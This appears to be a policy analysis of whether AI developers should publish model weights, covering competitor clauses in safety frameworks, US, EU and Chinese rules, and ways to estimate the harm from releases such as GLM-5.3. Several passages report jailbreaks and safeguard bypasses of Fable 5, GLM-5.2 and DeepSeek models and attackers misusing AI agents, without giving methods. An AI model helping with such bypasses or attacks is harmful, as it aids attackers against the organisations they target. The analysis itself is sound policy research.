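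A developer that correctly judges the model harmful can keep its own weights private, but there is a 59% chance that at least one of the other four developers will publish, so its restraint prevents the release in only 41% of cases. Restraint may still be worthwhile because it can delay the release in the remaining cases, but the developer can usually achieve more by also showing the others its evidence.

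A developer that favours publishing should ask why nobody else has done so. Suppose there are five developers, each judges correctly 80% of the time, and benefit and harm initially seem equally likely. If the other four have all concluded that publication would be harmful, the chance that it would be beneficial is about 1.5%. But if they withheld for commercial reasons, as companies that sell API access often do, their decisions are only weak evidence of harm, so the developer needs to know their reasons.

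Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share information or defer to the group. If the five developers voted and followed the majority, the chance of releasing the harmful model would fall from 67% to about 6%. But if each had a veto, the most pessimistic developer would decide. If each had a 20% chance of mistaking a beneficial model for a harmful one, at least one would block it 67% of the time. Competitors that agree on what to release may break antitrust law, so a company might need legal protection before joining such a vote.

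### Clauses that tie safeguards to a rival's

Several companies have written a version of the "someone else" argument into their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing severe risks. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen organisations with such frameworks compared their own risk with that of competitors' models, or appeared to allow the comparison, in the versions examined.

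| Company | Version | How other companies' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards in a similar case, subject to several conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may protect weights less strictly if equally capable public models have weaker security |
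| Meta | February 2025 | A model reaches the "critical" level only if a threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Meta's definition has a strange result when two companies have equally dangerous models. Neither model is critical on a literal reading, because an attacker without one could use the other to carry out the same threat.

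Anthropic has since replaced its policy. In earlier versions, it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the February 2026 version, it argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

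Anthropic's argument is sound if its rivals would have carried on regardless. But the change gives rivals less reason to expect Anthropic to hold back alone, which makes publishing more attractive in the payoff table. Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview two months after the change, so it had not given up restraint altogether.

OpenAI's clause has more conditions. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to confirm rigorously that the risk had changed, announce any adjustment, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

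According to Williams and colleagues, a company that wants to use such a clause has to verify that the rival's model has the dangerous ability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk. They doubt that companies can do this reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether its own model had definitely crossed a threshold. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret, and they cannot rigorously measure how well even their own safeguards work.

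If the rival's model has open weights, anyone can download it and test its abilities and refusals. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3 and easily got past the safeguards. The total risk is still hard to judge. Each new system can add to some dangers, such as AI systems escaping human control. If two models each have a 1% chance of causing such an event, the combined risk is almost 2%.

Williams and colleagues warn that these clauses could start a race to the bottom, in which the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's conditions offer some protection, because two companies that each promised to stay stricter than the other could not undercut each other. But a third company with weaker safeguards could still lead both to weaken theirs. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous requests, and an open-weight rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could let its own fall to 25% and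 still be stricter than the rival, so only its promise about total risk would prevent such a large cut.

One principle of European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, which makes a good system the standard instead of the weakest one. The law may also reject the argument that someone else would have caused the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. They raise similar liability as a possible risk for AI companies, not as settled law.

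There is still a good case for some adjustment. Once attackers can download an equivalent model, strict filters on a closed model stop fewer attackers but continue to hinder honest users, such as the Hugging Face investigators. Relaxing the filters only for vetted users would help defenders without giving attackers another unguarded model.

### Which rival a rule has to reach

A rule can bind developers that would not withhold weights voluntarily. The replacement lag ends with the first equivalent release, so a rule lengthens the lag only if it slows or stops the developer that would otherwise publish first. Suppose a Chinese company would publish an equivalent in five months and an American one in ten. A rule that stopped only the Chinese company would extend the lag from five months to ten, but a rule that stopped only the American company would not change it.

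A rule can also help without lengthening the lag. If it makes a developer remove dangerous biological information from the training data before publishing, the substitute arrives just as soon but does less harm.

### American reviews and testing bills

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government can switch off a closed American model. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports President Macron of France's warning that such a "switch" would damage American AI companies. The US government cannot switch off Chinese open-weight models, so a rule that covers only closed models can send customers to developers it does not cover.

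The government's programme for reviewing new models is voluntary. President Trump ordered it on 2 June, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says that the framework reportedly covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national-security risks, and that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

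On 4 August the White House told American companies that their Chinese rivals' open-weight models would be exempt from US tests, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering whether to add open-weight models later. The exemption makes little difference to Chinese companies, for which the tests would have been voluntary anyway. Oddly, though, it lets an American developer avoid the tests by publishing its weights, the one kind of release it cannot undo. Testing closed models can still give the government a few months' warning of what open ones will be able to do.

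Trump also signed an accord on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the work, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of these measures limits when a company may publish weights. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December.

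Two bills in Congress would make some checks compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. The review could take up to 60 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

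The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, but members can reintroduce them.

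Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, opposes a regulatory regime because he thinks it would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is a serious objection to writing particular tests into law, but a weaker one to a law that requires testing and lets the testers update the methods. The larger difficulty, which Amodei acknowledges, is that an American agency can't easily make a company in Beijing hand over its model.

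### European duties on open models

The European Union's AI Act already covers models offered in the EU, including foreign ones, whether or not their weights are published. It exempts developers of open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 calculations. ChinaTalk cites estimates that the largest Chinese models used about twice that amount, so publishing their weights would not exempt them from those duties.

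Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission enforces these duties, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These duties may improve a model before release, but they probably add little to the replacement lag, because the Act sets no waiting period. A foreign company with no business in the EU might also publish the files elsewhere, and Europeans could still download them. The EU's voluntary code of practice contains a version of the competitor clause. Williams and colleagues read it as letting companies consider comparable open models when deciding how strictly to protect their own weights, though it is less clear whether they can do the same for other safeguards.

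### Controls on chips and distillation

Limits on chips and distillation slow a rival's training rather than keep it from publishing. Suppose a Chinese developer needs five months to match an American model, including two months of training. If controls halve its computing power, training takes four months and the lag grows to seven. The effect is smaller when a rival only adds a skill to a model it already has, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

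The US Commerce Department enforces the chip controls, but its policy has shifted. In December 2025 the administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

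Distillation controls mostly depend on the companies that sell API access. These companies can detect and ban suspicious accounts, but a banned distiller can move to another company. Sharing information would help, and American laboratories have asked Congress for antitrust protection so they can cooperate against distillation and other security threats.

Neither kind of control restricts a developer that already has enough chips and its own training data. Both could also lead Chinese companies to invest more in replacements for American technology, so a longer lag this year might not last.

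### China's proposed export licences

The rule most likely to affect the lag directly may come from China. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed requiring a licence to export the weights of leading models. As ChinaTalk explains, the requirement would apply to a model if its training took at least 10^26 calculations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks among the world's top ten in a public evaluation.

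No released Chinese model is known to have reached the compute threshold, and only four, including Kimi K3, have two trillion parameters or more. None of Z.ai's models is that large, so a model like GLM-5.3 would need a licence only if it ranked in the top ten. That condition is broad, because the ranking can be based on a model's performance in a specialised field, its safety, its efficiency or how often people use it.

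The draft would also ban exports of certain technology for generating malicious code and require licences for some technology for finding software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). It is unclear whether officials will apply these categories to general-purpose models with strong hacking skills, but doing so could stop releases like those that ended Anthropic's head start.

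The new licences might stop very few releases. The state-run newspaper Global Times wrote in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licensing, with immediate approval once a company files. But the government would still have a record of each planned release and a procedure it could later tighten.

The plan could shorten the lag at first. It exempts technology that is already public, so a company that fears a refusal has a reason to publish before the rule takes effect. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the changes were still a proposal when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared on 3 December. Exporters must already register the listed technologies, though ChinaTalk notes that companies have to judge for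 themselves whether an open release counts.

### Proposals that would encourage open releases

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection for laboratories that cooperate on safety and to counter distillation. In return, any laboratory that used the protection would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

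The proposal would deliberately shorten the lag for models that pass, and might slow Chinese companies that rely on distillation. Its supporters argue that users would move from Chinese models to safer American ones. In a 2025 government test using common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American reference models complied with 8%. That difference matters for careless or unskilled users, but much less for attackers who can remove the refusals from any open-weight model.

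The releases would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that they helped rivals copy the laboratories' best work. The Manhattan Institute concedes that this leaves a narrow range of acceptable releases. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve models on time, so the law would need to let a laboratory miss a date when its model fails evaluation.

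The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would encourage American open models without restricting developers or setting conditions for release. The Commerce Department would look for barriers to the models' adoption, support their use, and publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from its sponsor's office. If the bill led more American companies to release open models, it would shorten the lag.

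### Talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China could cover the companies most likely to publish a substitute. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for joint guardrails but gave no details (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). No published term limits the release of weights.

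A limit on publishing weights would be unusually easy to monitor, because anyone can see when weights are published, whereas a company can train a model in secret. But published weights can't be recalled once a violation is noticed, so the agreement would need penalties large enough to deter companies beforehand, and each government would have to enforce them against its own developers. Biology may be the most promising subject for an agreement, since an engineered pandemic would threaten both countries.

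The arrangements compare as follows in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Which developers does it cover? | Who enforces it? | Effect on the replacement lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release review | Those with closed frontier models that volunteer | Nobody | None for open-weight rivals |
| White House accord | Six American companies | Their boards and auditors | Little or none |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Those with models that later rules would define | Commerce Department, with NSA reviews | Up to 60 days for companies within US reach |
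| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Those training the most capable models | Would depend on the final law | Probably small |
| EU AI Act | Those offering models in the EU, open or closed | European Commission | Probably small |
| US chip controls | Mainly Chinese ones, through their suppliers | Commerce Department | Longer if smuggling and rentals are limited |
| Distillation controls | Those that copy closed models | Mostly API providers | Longer for those that depend on copying |
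| Chinese export licences (draft) | Chinese ones with leading models | China's commerce ministry | Perhaps shorter at first; longer only if it refuses licences |
| Antitrust trade (proposal) | American ones that accept the protection | Would depend on the law | Shorter for models that pass evaluation |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act (bill) | None | Does not apply | Shorter if more American companies publish |
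| US–China talks | None yet | Nobody yet | None yet |

A developer can include a possible rule in its estimate of the lag by giving the rule a probability. Suppose it expects a lag of 6 months under present rules, and 10 months if China refuses licences for the most dangerous models. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will do so, the expected lag is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 months. The possible rule adds only 0.8 months to the estimate, but would add more if the developer had better evidence that China would enforce it.

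## Judging the effect when the alternative cannot be observed

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August 2026. From September, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. To find out whether the release caused the rise, investigators would have to compare that autumn with how it would have gone if Z.ai had kept the weights private, which they cannot observe.

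The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). Each option has a potential outcome, which is what would happen if someone chose it. If Y(publish) is the number of attacks when a developer publishes and Y(withhold) is the number when it doesn't, the effect of publishing is:

Y(publish) − Y(withhold)

The developer's choice turns one of these numbers into a fact, and the other stays unknown for good.

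Medical researchers can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug, so they give it to a randomly chosen half of a large group of patients and compare the two halves' averages. This works only if treating one patient doesn't affect the others. Published weights break that condition because they become available to everyone at once. If Z.ai publishes a model and Anthropic withholds one, attackers anywhere can use Z.ai's model against Anthropic's customers, so those customers are not an unaffected control group.

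### What analysts can still do

The economist Charles Manski showed how to calculate bounds, the highest and lowest effects that fit the evidence. Suppose investigators count 60 attacks in the month before a release and 90 in the month after. Without further assumptions, they know only that the release added at most 90 attacks and may have prevented some. If they assume that a release never reduces attacks, the effect is at least zero. If they also assume that there would have been at least 60 attacks in the second month without the release, the effect is at most 30.

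Critics can dispute both assumptions, since defenders also use open weights and the 60 attacks might have been a temporary surge. Stronger assumptions give narrower answers that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

A before-and-after study would attribute the whole increase of 30 attacks to the release. That is right only if nothing else changed the number of attacks. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the effect of the other changes and subtract it. For example, if attacks were already growing by 10 a month, the release added 20.

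Google's count of zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker has not yet fixed, shows how easily this method can mislead. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* reports an average of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month in 2026, with a jump to 22 in August. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the very end of that month. If it had published them on 31 July, the jump would have looked like strong evidence that the release did harm.

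Comparing different kinds of attack can remove some of these outside influences. Suppose that after a release, attacks on software flaws rise from 200 a month to 300, while phone scams, which the model does little to help, rise from 100 to 120. If both would have grown by 20% without the release, attacks on software flaws would have reached 240, so the release added 60. But some criminals may have switched from phone scams to attacking software. If scams would have reached 130 without this switching, the same calculation implies that attacks on software flaws would have reached 260 without the release, so it added only 40. Comparing countries requires the same assumption of equal growth, and is harder because weights that anyone can download become available in every country on the same day.

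Precedents from other technologies are useful if they resemble the release in the respect that matters. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an attack tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but in May the WannaCry attack used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers. This is good evidence that many people install fixes too late. It is much weaker evidence about the total harm from open weights, because EternalBlue exploited a single weakness, while a model can be used to exploit many and to help fix them.

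Forecasts recorded before a decision show what people expected without knowing the result. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume of cyberattacks over the next two years. British intelligence analysts use that phrase for a probability of at least 95%. In May 2025 the NCSC used the same phrase to forecast that AI tools would lead to more attacks by 2027 on systems without the latest security fixes. Because the NCSC made these forecasts before GLM-5.3 existed, an increase in attacks alone is weak evidence about that model. The method assumes that the forecasters understood the subject and that their forecast did not already include the release, but the NCSC may well have expected open models to improve.

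Many forecasts are too vague to check. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He spoke before the weights came out, but gave no measure or date. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, was more specific in June, when he said that his company would probably have an open model that rivalled Claude Fable 5 by the end of the year, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. But people can still argue about whether GLM-5.3 fulfilled this forecast. KIberblick notes that in Z.ai's own results the model narrowly beat Fable 5 at finding flaws but trailed it at exploiting them.

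### Break-even analysis

Instead of estimating an unknown quantity, a developer can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose withholding a model's weights would cost the public $30 million in lost benefits before a rival published an equivalent. The developer fears one kind of attack, which would do $10 billion of damage, but has no good estimate of its probability. Withholding is worthwhile if publishing would raise the probability by more than:

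$30 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.3%

The developer can now ask experts the simpler question of whether the increase is above or below 0.3 percentage points. If their estimates range from 0.5 to 5 points, the estimates differ by a factor of ten but all support withholding. If they range from 0.01 to 5 points, the disagreement affects the decision, and more research might be worth paying for.

The answer depends on what the developer treats as known. If the attack would do only $1 billion of damage, the break-even value is 3 percentage points. A developer unsure of both the probability and the damage should calculate the break-even probability for several levels of damage and publish all the results, so that it can't pick the most convenient one.

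### The access order of June 2026

The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 superficially resembles a natural experiment, because it suddenly removed two leading closed models and a strong open-weight model, GLM-5.2, appeared within days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives most of the dates, and Willison's *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) gives those for GLM-5.2.

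| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 13 June | Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding service |
| 16 June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
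| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, without mentioning any change for Fable 5. Fortune (2026) also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the later relaxation and said the government had worked with Anthropic on it for two weeks.

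*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 only one day after the order. That release was to subscribers, and the weights followed three days later. Nobody can train a model of this size in a few days, so Z.ai must have done nearly all the work before the order. At most, the order might have led Z.ai to change the release date. A release plan from before 12 June would show whether it did, but without one, the timing is no evidence that American restrictions cause Chinese releases.

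GLM-5.2 was also a poor substitute for the missing models. CAISI (2026) placed it four to six months behind the best American models. On AA-Briefcase, a test of writing business documents, it scored 1,266, compared with 1,587 for Fable 5 and 1,356 for Claude Opus 4.8. If these points work like chess ratings, judges comparing each model's work with GLM-5.2's would prefer Fable 5's about 86% of the time and Opus 4.8's about 63%.

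Opus 4.8 remained available throughout, so customers who lost Fable 5 could switch to a better substitute from the same company. Customers had most reason to choose GLM-5.2 if they wanted a model that no government could switch off, or if they wanted to pay less. Axios reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models, a saving that would have attracted users even without the order.

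To measure substitution, an analyst would need to know which models Fable 5's users turned to between 12 June and 1 July. But Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after only three days of availability, so few customers could have come to depend on it. Removing a model that companies had used for a year might lead many more of them to switch to open-weight models. Anthropic also kept the weights private before, during and after the order, so the episode is evidence about losing API access, and only indirectly about withholding weights.

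From 26 June, some US organisations had access to Mythos 5 again while Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting. If both groups recorded how many software flaws they fixed each week, the difference would suggest how much the model helped defenders. However, the government chose the US organisations, and it may have chosen ones with larger security teams. An analyst should therefore compare each group with its own record from before the order, when many of the partners were using the earlier Mythos Preview.

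The order's effect on safety depends on what attackers could have done with Fable 5. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's safeguards. Anthropic then tested weaker models and found that several, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code in the Amazon report. If these results are right, blocking Fable 5 did almost nothing to stop this misuse. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders with the report could repeat most of the test because anyone could buy access to most of those models.

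If ten million people each valued Fable 5 at 20 cents a day more than the next best model, the order cost them $38 million over about 19 days. To break even, it would have had to reduce the probability of a $1 billion attack by 3.8 percentage points. A reduction that large is hard to believe if attackers could get the same help elsewhere. It would be easier to believe if officials feared that the technique would soon unlock much more dangerous abilities, though Anthropic says the technique exposed none unique to Mythos.

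Some effects outlasted the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An evaluation that stopped on 1 July would leave out both the protection the filter provides and the harmless requests it blocks.

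### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a blog post about attacks it had seen since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes its main findings. Attackers were using agentic frameworks, programs that direct AI agents through the steps of an attack. Security professionals had developed these to test their clients' defences. The NCSC blamed their wide availability "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

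That sentence mentions both open weights and closed models, and the NCSC did not say how much each contributed. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights days before September began, so the model is an obvious possible cause. Hackers can adopt a new model quickly. Axios reported that within about a week of GLM-5.2's release, members of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its safeguards. But GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, so many criminals would first have had to rent or steal suitable computers.

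Several signs of the rise appeared before the weights were released. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, attacks with ARTEX, the framework that has drawn most attention, had begun by August. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* describes an August campaign in which attackers used language models against hundreds of organisations that ran PaperCut, a print-management program. In July, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) described better open models, a growing underground market in jailbroken ones, and hackers growing more comfortable with AI.

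Resold and stolen access to closed models could explain part of the rise. Help Net Security reports that intruders broke into companies' cloud accounts and ran up AI bills of more than $100,000 in a day. Underground shops sell such access for 10 cents to $25 per million tokens, according to IT-Administrator. Google also found an attacker's server, connected to both closed and locally run models, that could turn a newly published security fix into a working attack without human help. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) lists operations that Anthropic had disrupted by early September, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

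Closed models also became much better at hacking during 2026, which an analyst who looked only at open models would miss. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that two of OpenAI's newest models broke into a hardened test network in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, so an attacker with a resold account would get less help from them.

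Finally, defenders may have become better at noticing attacks. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* reports that enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspected intrusions, rose by 52% in a year. If the new members were attacked as often as the old ones, alerts would rise by 52% with no change in the attackers' behaviour. But that rise would be gradual over the year, not sudden in September. AI agents also leave obvious traces, so investigators who have learned to recognise ARTEX may now identify attacks they would once have attributed to ordinary hackers.

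Each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | What investigators should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's weights | Copies of GLM-5.3 on attackers' servers, and few similar attacks before late August |
| Earlier open models | The same servers running GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and a steady rise since June |
| Better attack frameworks | Attacks rising after each new framework or update, whichever model it runs |
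| Resold or stolen access to closed models | The frameworks' instructions in API providers' logs, and fewer attacks after providers cancel stolen accounts |
| Stronger closed models | Closed models behind the most difficult attacks, with jumps after their release |
| Better detection | No rise on decoy servers that researchers have monitored in the same way all year |

Decoy servers are especially useful because no honest person has a reason to visit them, so almost any activity is suspicious, and the data don't depend on victims reporting attacks. Counts of attackers' own machines would also help. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found attack frameworks on 8,105 machines. One count can't show a rise, but weekly counts since June, with the model each machine was using, could answer much of the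 question. Analysts would have to exclude machines that belong to security professionals, as some of these presumably do.

API providers could search their logs for the frameworks' instructions, but each has logs only for its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that capable attackers may choose open models to avoid such monitoring. If a search found many attackers, it would confirm that closed models were being misused. Finding few would suggest that attackers were using open-weight models, but only if all the large providers had searched and resellers had not disguised the requests.

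Official British statistics are of little help. Martin's account of the NCSC's post gives no number for the rise. The agency's annual figures end on 31 August, three days after the weights came out, and may not be comparable from year to year. Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives 204 nationally significant attacks for the year to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* gives 80 for the following year. Yet in April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive said the rate was still about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At that rate the total would have reached 80 in 20 weeks. The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, and anyone using these figures as a baseline should first ask the agency whether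 it did.

Even good investigations would leave many cases unresolved, which can make a model's share of attacks very uncertain. Suppose there were 180 AI-assisted attacks in October, and investigators identified the model in 60 of them, including 24 that used GLM-5.3. Its share of all 180 attacks could be anywhere from 13%, if none of the other 120 used it, to 80%, if all of them did. Investigators could narrow the range by assuming that the 60 cases are typical, but attackers who run a model privately are probably harder to identify than those who leave records with an API provider.

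A model's share of attacks can also overstate the harm its release added, because some attackers would have used another model instead. Suppose a framework produces 60 successful attacks a month with GLM-5.2 and 80 with GLM-5.3. Investigators would trace all 80 to GLM-5.3, but publishing it added only 20. Without the framework, there might have been 10 attacks a month with either model. The framework and the model each made the other more dangerous, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages that add up to 100.

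On the evidence so far, cheap AI tools probably contributed to the rise, which probably began before GLM-5.3 could have affected it. GLM-5.3's weights may have made the rise steeper. The NCSC observed that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, such as leaked passwords and badly configured services. KIberblick reports that, by Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3's hacking improved most in the later stages of exploiting software flaws. That improvement adds little to attacks of the kind the NCSC observed. Older open models could probably have run many of these attacks, which is a reason to expect that withholding GLM-5.3 alone would have prevented only a small part of the rise. That expectation would probably be wrong if most of the attackers' servers held copies of GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 succeeded much less often in the same frameworks.

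### Choosing when people dispute the probabilities

A developer has to choose before it has any such evidence, and its advisers may disagree widely about the danger. Suppose it scores three options by their effects on the public, using these invented figures.

| Option | If the model is safe | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 10 | −40 |
| API access | 6 | −10 |
| Vetted access | 1 | −2 |

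The usual approach is to choose the option with the highest expected value, the average of its two scores weighted by their probabilities. If the model is dangerous with probability p, publishing is worth 10 − 50p, API access 6 − 16p and vetted access 1 − 3p. Publishing is best when p is below about 12%, API access between 12% and 38%, and vetted access above 38%.

The objection is that this precision is false when nobody knows p. A developer would publish at an estimate of 11% and choose API access at 13%, but no available test could distinguish between those two values. The person making the estimate may also work for a company that profits from one of the two choices. Averaging the advisers' estimates helps a little, but the result then depends on whom the developer asked.

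Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, doesn't require probabilities. Regret is the difference between an option's score and the best score available in the same situation. If the model turns out to be dangerous, a developer that published scores −40 when it could have scored −2, so its regret is 38. The largest possible regret is 38 for publishing, 8 for API access and 9 for vetted access. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is API access.

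This rule can give strange results when the list of options changes. Suppose the developer adds internal use, with a score of zero in both situations. The best score for a dangerous model is now 0 instead of −2, so the largest regret for API access rises to 10, while the largest for vetted access stays at 9. Under the rule, the developer should now switch to vetted access because of an option it won't choose. The rule also ignores probabilities, which is a drawback when one situation is very unlikely. It gives the same answer whether the chance of danger is 30% or one in a million.

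A developer can also prefer options that it can reverse, because it may learn something while it waits. That rules out publishing the weights for now and leaves API access or vetted access. But publishing will be just as irreversible next year, so a developer that always follows this rule will never publish. Waiting can also have permanent effects. A patient who would have benefited from a new treatment this year may die before it arrives, and customers who have built their systems around one closed supplier may find it hard to leave.

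None of these rules is good enough alone, but a developer can use them together. It can first calculate the expected value of each option at both ends of the disputed range. If the advisers' estimates run from 15% to 35%, API access has the higher expected value throughout, so the dispute doesn't affect the choice. If they run from 2% to 30%, the developer should compare the losses from each mistake. Choosing API access for a safe model loses 4 units, while publishing a dangerous one loses 30 units compared with API access. That difference justifies starting with API access, as long as the developer sets a date to reconsider and says what result would lead it to publish.

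### What a developer should record

Others can check a decision fairly only if they know what the developer believed when it made it. After a disaster, people tend to remember the warnings, and after a quiet year they tend to forget them. The developer should therefore write down the following before it acts:

- the options it considered, and its reason for rejecting each one
- the baseline, including the models that attackers and honest users could already get
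- its estimates of the added harm, the lost benefit and the replacement lag, each with a range and the evidence behind it
- the break-even values, and the rule it used to choose
- how much money it expected to make under each option
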